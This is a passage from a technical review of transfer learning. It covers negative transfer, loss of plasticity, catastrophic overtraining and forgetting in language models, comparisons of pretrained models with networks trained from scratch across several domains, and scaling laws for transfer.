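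Ash and Adams noticed that, after a warm start, unseen images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones. To correct this, they multiplied every weight by a number below 1 and added a little noise. In a simple network with three layers, multiplying the weights by 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. The same class still has the highest score, but the network is much less confident, so familiar images produce substantial gradients again. In a test where images arrived 1,000 at a time, this method matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch and took less time. In the early 1990s, Pratt had also rescaled source weights, which made them easier to change after transfer.

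None of these experiments used data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) or lowered the learning rate during training, although most practical recipes do both. The harm also depended on having plenty of target data, since pretraining usually helped when the target dataset was small.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to distinguish two classes of photographs, such as cats and houses, from the large labelled collection ImageNet. The network made 250 passes over 1,200 images, then took a test on 200 new ones before starting the next task. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, and the researchers never retested old tasks, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network had become worse at learning. They call this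 loss of plasticity.

On early tasks the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model at any learning rate shown, and at some they did worse. Each curve is an average of 30 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned five classes of CIFAR-100, then ten, then fifteen and so on, always training on the images from every class so far. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues trained a control copy on the same classes from random weights. The network with earlier training was more accurate at first. It started to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the control's, so transfer turned from positive to negative as the earlier training accumulated. This network did use data augmentation and a falling learning rate, so omitting those techniques can't fully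 explain Ash and Adams's result.

More and more hidden units had stopped responding to almost all images, and the remaining ones had become less diverse. Dohare and colleagues reset a few of the least-used units to random weights during training, at a rate of about one unit every 200 updates in the last layer. The loss of plasticity disappeared, which suggests that inactive units were part of the cause. However, the resets also help keep weights small, and a penalty on large weights reduced the problem in many tests without any resets.

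Plasticity can also decline when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues used RL to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Even on a fixed task, the training data in RL change whenever the learner's behaviour changes.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that deep learning "does not work" where learning must continue, but they acknowledge that plasticity may not decline at all over a small number of tasks. Their conclusion is too broad for language models, which typically go through a handful of training stages instead of 2,000 tasks.

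### Overtraining a language model

For language models, the more practical worry is that a single, very long pretraining stage could make later fine-tuning less successful. Springer, Goyal and colleagues investigated this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), using OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Its developers had released checkpoints from various points in pretraining, up to about 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of these checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

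Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints with more pretraining did better on every test. But after fine-tuning on a set of 180,000 instructions and responses, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the quality of responses to instructions. It also did 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the losses here were small.

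When they instead fine-tuned the checkpoints to handle images, extra pretraining kept improving scores on image tasks but also increased forgetting, as scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, eventually declined. Neither result counts as negative transfer, because neither comparison includes a control model trained from scratch.

The released checkpoints can't show that the extra text caused the decline. Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of pretraining, and all of these checkpoints came from one run. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint had therefore been trained on more text than the 2.3-trillion-token one and had reached a lower learning rate. Either difference could have made it harder to fine-tune.

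To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. Each model had its own schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of its run, so models with different amounts of pretraining all finished at the same rate.

The first test involved no fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured the change in perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. They call this trend progressive sensitivity. These invented figures show how it can outweigh the benefit of a better base model:

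| Pretraining tokens | Perplexity before noise | Increase caused by noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| 32 billion | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| 128 billion | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The base model improves throughout, but the last column falls and then rises. From 8 to 32 billion tokens, the model gains 4 points and loses only 1 to extra sensitivity. From 32 to 128 billion, it gains 2 and loses 4. In the real experiments, the turning point came after fewer tokens when there was more noise.

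Springer and colleagues also derive the turning point for a simple linear model that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, each with d rows and d columns. Pretraining teaches this model one feature at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error. But noise in one matrix is multiplied by the weights in the other, so larger weights amplify it. For noise of size γ, the new feature adds 2dγ²σ to the error. In the idealised case, the total change is

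σ(2dγ² − σ).

With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 0.2. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the noisy model's error by 0.15, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Long pretraining eventually reaches features so weak that learning them raises the noisy model's error.

Fine-tuning changes weights more systematically than noise does, but the results were similar. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning moved the weights about equally far regardless of how long pretraining had lasted, but did more damage after longer pretraining. When the learning rate was high enough, perplexity on web text after fine-tuning first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer, and sometimes perplexity on the target task did too.

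Springer and colleagues chose a new learning rate for each model, as a developer would in practice, by picking the rate that gave the best result on the target task. Extra pretraining still eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets in their main results, and on the target task for two. Smaller learning rates could limit the forgetting, but the models then learned less of the target task.

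### More text or a lower learning rate

The learning rate also turned out to matter because of the curvature, or sharpness, of the pretraining loss. Near a minimum, if fine-tuning moves the weights a distance r in a direction with curvature κ, the pretraining loss rises by about ½κr². Doubling the curvature therefore doubles the forgetting caused by the same movement.

A high learning rate keeps a network from settling into sharply curved minima. On the one-dimensional loss ½κx², where κ is the curvature, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηκ)x. If κ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, but anywhere the curvature is below 200 at a learning rate of 0.01.

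In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found signs of this in released language models. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, and its sharpness stayed flat during that phase. When its developers began lowering the rate, sharpness rose steeply and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped. If more text were enough to cause overtraining, forgetting should also have grown steadily during the constant phase.

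Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly by pretraining models on the same data with and without lowering the learning rate. Before fine-tuning, the models with a constant rate scored 1.7 points below the best of the others at 1 billion weights and 0.8 points below at 8 billion. After supervised fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above the best of the others. A lead of 0.3 could easily be noise, but the order reversed at both sizes.

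These findings seem to conflict with Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, in which models with more pretraining were more fragile even though every model finished at a learning rate of zero. But those runs matched only the final learning rate. The schedule stretched with the length of the run, so a model trained on 128 billion tokens spent 32 times as many steps at low rates as one trained on 4 billion. Fragility may depend more on the number of tokens processed at a low learning rate than on the total number, which would fit both sets of results.

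A result from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, supports this reading. They trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and varied the length of the final phase, in which the learning rate falls. The best base model came from using the last 20% of training for this phase, but using only the last 5%, the shortest setting they tried, led to the least forgetting for a given amount of learning on the new task.

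They also changed sharpness more directly. Their optimiser first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. After fine-tuning on code to the same target loss, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 for a model pretrained in the usual way, but by only 0.1 for one pretrained with this optimiser. The flatter models also forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared base models of equal quality, so the difference was not simply due to undertraining. This is the best evidence that sharpness causes part of the forgetting, though a small model's limited capacity may contribute too. The two papers share three authors, so this is not a fully independent check.

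The curvature formula predicts the amount of damage poorly. Springer and colleagues found that it underestimated the harm from large changes to the weights, while Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated the harm. The two groups used different models and fine-tuning data, which may account for the disagreement.

In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on two of the kinds of instruction data that Springer and colleagues had used. Extra pretraining did less harm when they switched gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, or used replay throughout, so a checkpoint's sharpness doesn't by itself determine how much it will forget.

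### Whether size protects a model

Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in the 7-billion-weight OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens. This could mean that larger models don't overtrain, or only that this one had not trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to deteriorate after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. At 3 trillion tokens, the larger model had trained on only about 430 per weight, and it would need 17.5 trillion to reach the same ratio. Nobody has shown that this ratio determines when deterioration begins, but some released models are not far from 2,500 tokens per weight. Llama-3-8B, for instance, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight.

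Other experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of size, perhaps because they measured different kinds of harm. Ramasesh and colleagues widened their networks, increasing the number of weights roughly tenfold. The wider networks learned each task better but forgot roughly the same share of the first one. In a simpler version of their own experiment, Dohare and colleagues compared networks with 100 to 10,000 units per layer. The larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

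A controlled experiment can establish a cause in the networks it tests. For example, restoring the upper layers brought back a lost skill, and pretraining that reached flatter minima of the loss reduced forgetting. The same causes may operate in much larger models, but experiments on small models can't show how strong they would be there or whether other causes would outweigh them.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested whether small disturbances during fine-tuning lead a network to a different solution. Longer pretraining made small image networks more stable, but it sometimes made language models, including OLMo, less stable.

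## Comparing pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch

Ash and Adams could detect negative transfer only because they also trained networks from random weights. Studies of large pretrained models need the same control, because a fine-tuned network can score well for reasons unrelated to its pretraining. Its architecture may suit the task, or the target dataset may be large enough for the network to learn the task from that data alone.

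Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EMG-FM-BENCH*, tested nine pretrained models on electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles. After fine-tuning, a small version of MOMENT, a general model of measurements over time, averaged 60.1% accuracy over 19 classification datasets, the best result of the nine. The same network averaged 57.4% when trained from random weights, still higher than any of the other eight models with pretraining. Pretraining improved MOMENT's average by only 2.7 percentage points, so anyone who saw only the fine-tuned scores would probably have overestimated its effect.

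A properly matched control, trained from scratch, also uses the same input processing and output layer as the pretrained network. Researchers still have to choose how long to train the control and with what settings, and those choices can change which network performs better.

### Image recognition from 2014 to 2020

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into two tasks, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each. They trained an eight-layer network on A, copied its first few layers into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained the new network on B. When they froze the copied layers, the first two worked almost as well for B as layers trained on B, but copying more layers lowered accuracy.

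Copying frozen layers from a network trained on task A can lower accuracy on task B because the later layers are too specialised for A, or because copying separates neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other. To test for the second cause, Yosinski and colleagues also copied frozen layers from a network trained on B and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy still fell when the cut came in the middle of the network, because training the upper layers alone could not restore their fit with the lower ones. Specialisation was the main cause of the loss only when they copied six or seven layers. The loss from specialisation was greater for dissimilar tasks. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 8% between random halves of ImageNet and by 25% between man-made objects and natural ones.

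Fine-tuning the copied layers removed these losses and made the networks 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained on B from scratch. Their total training was twice as long, but training on B twice, for the same total time, did not produce the same improvement. So something learned from A still helped after 450,000 further updates on a large target dataset.

Four years later, *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) found that the advantage could disappear if the control trained for long enough. The networks located objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They were scored on average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding every object and drawing an accurate box around it. After 180,000 updates, the usual stopping point for fine-tuning, the pretrained network scored 40.3 and the control 36.8. After 540,000 updates, they scored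 41.1 and 41.3. A researcher who stopped at the usual point would have mistaken faster early learning for a lasting benefit.

He and colleagues point out that the longer schedule is arguably fairer, since the pretrained network had already made about 100 passes over ImageNet. They also found a reason others had struggled to train such detectors from scratch. Many networks rescale their signals using averages over each batch of images, and these averages are unreliable when large images require small batches. A pretrained network can keep using the averages from pretraining, but a network trained from scratch has none. For both networks, He and colleagues used rescaling methods that don't rely on averages over small batches.

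The control caught up even with less than a tenth of the COCO images, but not with much less than that:

| COCO training images | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 images, the control fitted its training data as well as the pretrained network did, so its problem was overfitting, not slow learning. On PASCAL VOC, another collection of photographs, the control never caught up even with 15,000 images, although 10,000 were enough on COCO. He and colleagues suspect that this is because VOC has fewer categories and fewer objects per image, about 2.3 compared with 7 in COCO. The object counts are consistent with this. The 15,000 VOC images contain roughly 35,000 labelled objects, while on COCO the control failed with about 25,000 objects (3,500 images) and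 succeeded with about 70,000 (10,000 images).

Pretraining also helped less when the task required precise positions. The network trained from scratch did slightly better than the pretrained one when the box drawn around an object had to match it closely, and it learned to locate people's joints without any extra training time. ImageNet labels record what a picture contains but not where, so training on them gives little direct practice in finding positions.

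In 2019, Raghu and colleagues reported that ImageNet pretraining added little accuracy on two large medical-imaging tasks, and that small, simple networks did about as well as the standard ImageNet architectures. Pretraining did speed up learning, but some of the speedup came from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than the features they encoded. In 2020, Zoph and colleagues found negative transfer on COCO, a standard object detection benchmark. Pretraining improved accuracy when they used a fifth of the labelled images but reduced it when they used all of them. Stronger data augmentation made pretraining even less useful.

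Since then, both the networks and their pretraining have changed. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, collected results in which larger networks did better on ImageNet and extra source data improved them further. They conclude that large modern networks probably overfit when trained from scratch on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. As networks grow, a dataset that was once large enough for a network trained from scratch to catch up with a pretrained one may become too small. Pretraining also no longer depends on labelled photographs, because many models now learn by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled data or by predicting what comes next. A model for brain signals can therefore pretrain on brain signals.

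### Nine models on muscle signals

Wu and colleagues compared each of their nine models with a matched control on all 19 datasets. Most of the datasets involve recognising hand gestures, and the others involve walking and similar movements. Pretraining raised accuracy in 106 of the 171 comparisons, by 3.3 points on average over all of them. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Pretrained, frozen | Pretrained, fine-tuned | From scratch |
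|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-S | 41.9% | 60.1% | 57.4% |
| MOMENT-B | 52.2% | 46.8% | 57.3% |
| Chronos-2-B | 29.4% | 56.5% | 40.4% |
| TimesFM | 29.4% | 37.9% | 31.6% |
| Lag-Llama | 21.6% | 38.0% | 42.6% |
| BRANT | 18.2% | 22.8% | 20.8% |

Chronos-2-B, which originally learned to forecast many kinds of time series, gained 16 points from pretraining. Its frozen features were of little use to a linear classifier, yet they were an excellent starting point for further training. (The linear classifiers trained at a very low learning rate, so the frozen scores may understate what the features contain.)

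The larger MOMENT model, MOMENT-B, lost 10.5 points. It did better frozen than fine-tuned, which suggests that fine-tuning damaged useful features, as Kumar and colleagues describe. On HD-EMG, a set of walking recordings, the frozen model reached 78.5%, while both the fine-tuned model and the control reached about 66%. Pretraining helped there, but only when the network kept its pretrained features. Across all 19 datasets, however, even the frozen model trailed the control by 5 points, so gentler fine-tuning would have had to improve on the frozen features for pretraining to help overall.

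Some of the other losses look like failed training runs. On NinaPro DB7, fine-tuned Lag-Llama reached 5.8% accuracy against 44.3% for its control, and its score averaged over classes was 0.5%, which is typical of a network that gives nearly the same answer to every input. On 3DC, another gesture dataset, the same model reached 83.9% against 28.2% for its control. It is more likely that the shared training recipe sometimes failed from one starting point or the other than that Lag-Llama's features are very useful for one set of hand gestures and harmful for another.

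Similarity between the source and target signals poorly predicted how much pretraining helped. BRANT was pretrained on about a terabyte of recordings from inside the human brain. Like EMG, these recordings are electrical signals from the body, but BRANT gained only 2 points from pretraining. It also performed badly when trained from scratch, so its architecture or the training recipe may have prevented it from benefiting from its pretraining.

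MOMENT may have done well from scratch because Wu and colleagues passed its features for each electrode to the classifier separately, whereas they averaged every other model's features over the electrodes. Recognising a gesture depends heavily on which muscle is active, and averaging can blur that information. This difference does not affect the comparison between each model and its own control, because the features were combined in the same way for both.

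### Whether more labels shrink the benefit

Results from He and colleagues suggest that pretraining matters most when target data are scarce, but a large comparison on brain signals found the opposite. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) built EEG-Arena, a test suite for electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Its tasks include identifying sleep stages, detecting seizures and working out which hand a person is imagining moving. For ten pretrained models, the researchers trained matched controls on between 2% and 100% of the labelled training examples and kept the test set fixed.

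Every pretrained model beat its control when trained with all the labels, by 8.2% on average, but the average lead was 0.4% with 2% of the labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies general features, and that a network needs enough labelled examples to connect them to a specific task. The small lead with 2% of the labels could also be a floor effect. If neither network has enough examples to do much better than guessing, pretraining can't produce a large difference.

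The two sets of results are compatible if the benefit of pretraining first rises and then falls as the number of labelled examples grows. The COCO figures provide slight evidence of this, since the pretrained network led by 6.4 points with 1,000 images, 6.7 with 3,500 and 0.1 with 10,000. EEG datasets are often small, so even their full training sets may be too small for the benefit to have started falling. If so, the benefit in EEG-Arena should eventually shrink as researchers collect more labelled recordings, but nobody has tested this.

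The EEG controls may also have needed more training, as the COCO controls still did after 180,000 updates. Eight of the ten pretrained models were already ahead after one pass through the data, so part of the final gap may be left over from that early lead. But each pass through a larger dataset contains more updates, which should help a slow-starting control catch up. Undertraining therefore doesn't easily explain why the gap widened with more labels.

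### How much pretraining, and for what

Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining. They pretrained REVE-base, an architecture with 69 million weights, six times on between 600 and 30,000 hours of EEG. After fine-tuning, the model with the most pretraining scored 6.69 points higher than the one with the least when the test recordings came from people in the training set, and 4.22 points higher when they came from new people. The smaller gain on new people suggests that some of what the model learned from the extra data was useful only with labelled examples from the same person.

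Because the architecture, pretraining objective and optimiser stayed the same, this is good evidence that more pretraining data helped. Released models differ in data and training as well as size, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. In EEG-Arena, for example, larger models were often no better than smaller ones, and REVE-base beat a version with 408 million weights on some groups of tasks.

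More pretraining does not always help. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, pretrained networks to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings of symbols. They then tested how well the networks could predict 36 chemical properties, such as whether a molecule inhibits HIV. Larger networks mostly predicted better. But for a single network with 4.87 million weights, pretraining loss fell throughout four passes over the data, while results after fine-tuning levelled off before the end of the first pass.

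In 26 of the 36 tasks, linear probes on the frozen features tended to get worse as the pretraining loss improved. The network was getting better at filling in hidden symbols in molecules, a skill the target tasks didn't need. It kept improving at this even on molecules from those tasks, so unfamiliar molecules were not the reason for the decline.

The kind of sharpness that Rofin and colleagues measured in language models doesn't explain this decline either. Sagawa and Kojima kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, and the average curvature of the loss fell during pretraining. The network's small size is a more likely factor. Each pass gave it about 8,700 symbols per weight, far more than the 2,500 tokens per weight at which OLMo-1B began to deteriorate, although symbols in a molecule are not directly comparable to words. With so little capacity, the network may have lost general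 features in becoming slightly better at filling in symbols.

Sagawa and Kojima describe some of the declines as negative transfer. That label fits only where a result also falls below that of their first checkpoint, which they saved before any pretraining.

The pretraining objective also affects which tasks benefit. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models pretrained on prostate MRI scans. ProFound learned to reconstruct hidden parts of scans. ProViCNet learned by contrastive training, which makes the features of related image patches similar and those of unrelated patches different. Its training also used the locations of biopsy-confirmed lesions.

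ProFound was most useful for repairing images. It beat a specialised network by 20.7% at correcting distortions and by 15.9% at sharpening low-resolution scans. It scored 0.634 at classifying how suspicious a scan looked, against 0.620 for a control trained from scratch, a negligible difference. Huang and colleagues found that ProViCNet, by contrast, did best at classification and at outlining lesions.

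The specialised networks had different architectures, so those percentages don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Training times offer a better comparison, because Huang and colleagues measured them against matched controls. Fine-tuning ProFound took 31% as long as training from scratch for distortion correction, but 72% as long for classification. Fine-tuning ProViCNet took 50% as long for distortion correction and 45% as long for classification. This pattern agrees with He and colleagues' finding that pretraining on object classification did little to help networks locate objects. However, the comparison covers only two models, which differ in architecture and use of lesion labels as well as in their objective.

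Huang and colleagues propose predicting the benefit from how far a model's features move during fine-tuning, since small movements went with large gains. But this movement can be measured only after fine-tuning, which is too late to help choose a pretrained model. They also say that ProFound's feature-producing layers were frozen during fine-tuning, but then the features should not have moved.

### Tuning budgets

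Pretrained and random weights often need different learning rates. A pretrained network may need small steps to preserve its features, while a randomly started one has to move much further. In this invented example, the choice of a single shared rate determines the conclusion:

| Learning rate | Pretrained | From scratch | Apparent effect of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 70% | +10 |
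| High | 72% | 78% | −6 |
| Best rate for each | 80% | 78% | +2 |

Wu and colleagues used one recipe for all nine models, both pretrained and trained from scratch, with a learning rate of 0.00006 and at most 50 passes through the data. They say they wanted to compare the models under standard conditions rather than find the best performance of each. MOMENT-B and BRANT trained in smaller batches because of their size. Each control used the same batch size as its pretrained counterpart, but small batches make updates noisier, which may do more damage to weights that are already good. MOMENT-B's loss of 10.5 points is therefore negative transfer under this recipe, and another recipe might well reduce it.

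Plested and Gedeon reach a similar conclusion about image classification. They argue that many reported failures of transfer occur because researchers use settings designed for large target datasets that closely resemble the source, even when the target dataset is smaller and less similar. Better settings would improve the pretrained network in those cases.

He et al.'s finding that a network trained from scratch can match a pretrained one is more convincing because the tuning favored the pretrained network. For the smaller COCO datasets, they searched for the pretrained network's best settings and used the same settings for the network trained from scratch, which still caught up with 10,000 images or more. With 1,000 images, they also searched for the best settings for the network trained from scratch. This raised its score from 3.5 to 5.4, still well below the pretrained network's 9.9,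 so poor tuning could explain only part of the gap. A fair general rule is to give both networks the same number of trial runs and let each use its best settings.

How a comparison should count the cost of pretraining depends on its purpose. A hospital that downloads a pretrained model for free only has to consider the training it does itself, so a head start is a real benefit even if a network trained from scratch would eventually catch up. A laboratory deciding whether to pretrain a new model has to pay for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and might do better to spend the money on labelled data for the target task.

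### Overlap between pretraining and test data

Unlike a network trained from scratch, a pretrained network may already have been trained on recordings from the test set. Even without labels, it could have learned the quirks of those recordings, so overlap tends to exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. Chen and colleagues excluded a model's result on a task from their overall comparisons if the model's pretraining data directly overlapped with that task's dataset.

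Pretraining and test data can also overlap in less obvious ways that are harder to exclude. Six of EEG-Arena's 23 datasets come from Temple University Hospital. A model pretrained without any recordings from one of these datasets could still have learned from recordings made on the same hospital's equipment, and possibly from some of the same patients.

The target data can contain a similar problem. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks was to tell from leg muscle signals whether a person had ever had a knee injury. In the main comparison, the same people appeared in the training and test sets, so a network could recognise each person and remember the answer. Pretraining raised Chronos-2-B's accuracy on this task from 60.0% to 95.9%, but when Wu and colleagues tested the pretrained model on new people, its accuracy was 41.7%, worse than guessing. Pretraining had apparently made the network better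 at recognising individuals rather than injuries. The model's largest gain on a leg-muscle task was therefore probably an artefact of how the data were divided. Without this dataset, its average gain falls from 16.0 to 14.9 points, so it still benefits clearly from pretraining.

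## Scaling laws fitted to transfer and forgetting

Comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch measures the benefit of pretraining for one network and one amount of target data. To predict the benefit at other sizes, researchers train many networks and fit a formula to the results. They usually use a power law, y = c · x^a, in which multiplying x by ten always multiplies y by 10^a (about 3.2 when a = 0.5). On a graph whose axes both go up in powers of ten, a power law is a straight line with slope a. Researchers fit it by finding the line that passes closest to the measured points, but the line may not hold beyond them.

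### Pretraining in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They pretrained language models on 24 billion characters of English text, fine-tuned them on varying amounts of Python code, and measured the loss on unseen Python. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on 1 million characters, and a model trained from scratch needs 51 million characters to reach the same loss. Pretraining has then replaced 50 million characters of Python. They call this number the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted it with

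D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters used for fine-tuning and N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python therefore gets

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 140 million characters,

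or about 475 times its fine-tuning data. Reading the same case off their measured curves, Hernandez and colleagues put it at about 1,000 times. A single formula fitted to models whose sizes span four orders of magnitude can easily miss one of them by a factor of two, so it is better for trends than for individual predictions.

With ten times as much Python data, D_T is only 1.5 times as large, and the multiplier falls from 475 to 72. With ten times as many weights, D_T is 2.4 times as large, about the same increase as from a hundred times as much Python. Someone who can't collect more target data may therefore gain a lot by switching to a larger pretrained model. Models trained from scratch on a small, fixed amount of Python stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained ones kept improving.

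When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000, α fell to 0.096 and β stayed at 0.38. In the example above, these values raise D_T to about 550 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller α to mean that the source and target data are closer, and suggest that β depends only on the architecture and the target. They tested only two pretraining mixtures and one target, which is not much evidence for either claim.

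They also checked whether stray Python in the English text could explain the result. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on Python amounting to 0.3% of the English text. If the text had contained that much Python, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data. It grew by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original benefit must have come from the English.

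### Ossification

The fit holds only when target data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as no more than a tenth of the amount that would bring a model within about 1% of its best possible loss. Well above that limit, pretraining made their smallest models worse. Among models with about a million weights and more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, those trained from scratch beat the pretrained ones, which never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of that size should need. They called this ossification, on the idea that pretraining hardens the weights until they no longer adapt well.

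Ossification is negative transfer, which the formula can't represent because k, D_F and N are all positive, making D_T positive too. Zoph and colleagues found a similar effect on COCO, where pretraining hurt object detection only when they used all the labelled images. However, Hernandez and colleagues used training settings chosen for learning English from scratch, and they acknowledge that better tuning might have prevented the ossification and that large models might behave differently.

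### The transfer gap

The formula for D_T has no variable for the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used one that does, borrowed from earlier work on images. After p steps of pretraining and fine-tuning on f examples, the loss on the target is

L = (A · p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E.

E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because no model can predict text perfectly. More pretraining shrinks A · p^(−a) towards zero but doesn't affect G, the transfer gap. Only fine-tuning data can reduce G's contribution to the loss.

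Barnett fine-tuned checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, an open language model, on small samples from five datasets. The last two columns below, calculated from the fitted coefficients, show how much of the removable loss, L − E, would disappear if the final checkpoint had twice as much pretraining or twice as much fine-tuning data.

| Target data | Transfer gap G | Twice the pretraining | Twice the fine-tuning data |
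|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 3% | 8% |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 6% | 10% |
| Genome of a cat | 0.55 | 0.6% | 15% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 8% | 4% |

More pretraining would barely improve results on the encyclopedia of a fictional universe, whose facts appear nowhere else. On mathematics papers, it would help more than extra fine-tuning data, but this estimate is uncertain: the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0.17. Doubling the pretraining of a large model also costs far more than doubling a small sample of papers.

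Barnett had expected a large gap for the genome, since DNA is nothing like English. Barnett's explanation is that the sequence contains little a model can learn, so pretraining can leave only a small gap. The last two columns support this, because they show that more pretraining would barely help with the genome while more DNA would help a lot. G alone is therefore a poor measure of how different two datasets are. It was larger for the Enron emails, which were in Pythia's pretraining data, than for the genome.

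This formula can't describe overtraining, because its predicted loss always falls as pretraining gets longer. It also leaves out model size, and Barnett warns against applying the results to much larger models.

### Heart recordings and particle jets

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the formula for D_T to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They pretrained networks to recognise six heart conditions in 2.3 million recordings and fine-tuned them on six other tasks. Pretraining saved labelled data on every task, but the exponents differed greatly from those for Python. On three tasks close to the pretraining task, the exponents for fine-tuning data were 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 for Python. With an exponent of 1.78, ten times as much fine-tuning data makes D_T about 60 times as large, so the multiplier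 rises sixfold instead of falling as it does for Python.

The exponent was only 0.42 on a more distant task, detecting structural heart disease. Closer tasks therefore had larger exponents, whereas Hernandez and colleagues interpret a larger exponent as a sign that tasks are further apart. The exponent for model size was negative throughout, so pretraining saved more data for smaller models.

Li and colleagues estimated these exponents from randomly chosen points on smoothed curves, so the exact values are not very reliable. The values may be so high because the loss of a network trained from scratch hardly changes once it has plenty of data, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge amount of extra data. Hernandez and colleagues had the same difficulty with Python when data were plentiful.

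Exponents can also depend on what a network was pretrained on. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They estimated the best combination of model size and target data for each level of computing power. Without pretraining, the best way to use ten times the computing power was to train a model 3.3 times as large on 3.0 times as much data. After pretraining on a varied set of simulated jets, the best way was to train a model 1.7 times as large on 6.0 times as much data.

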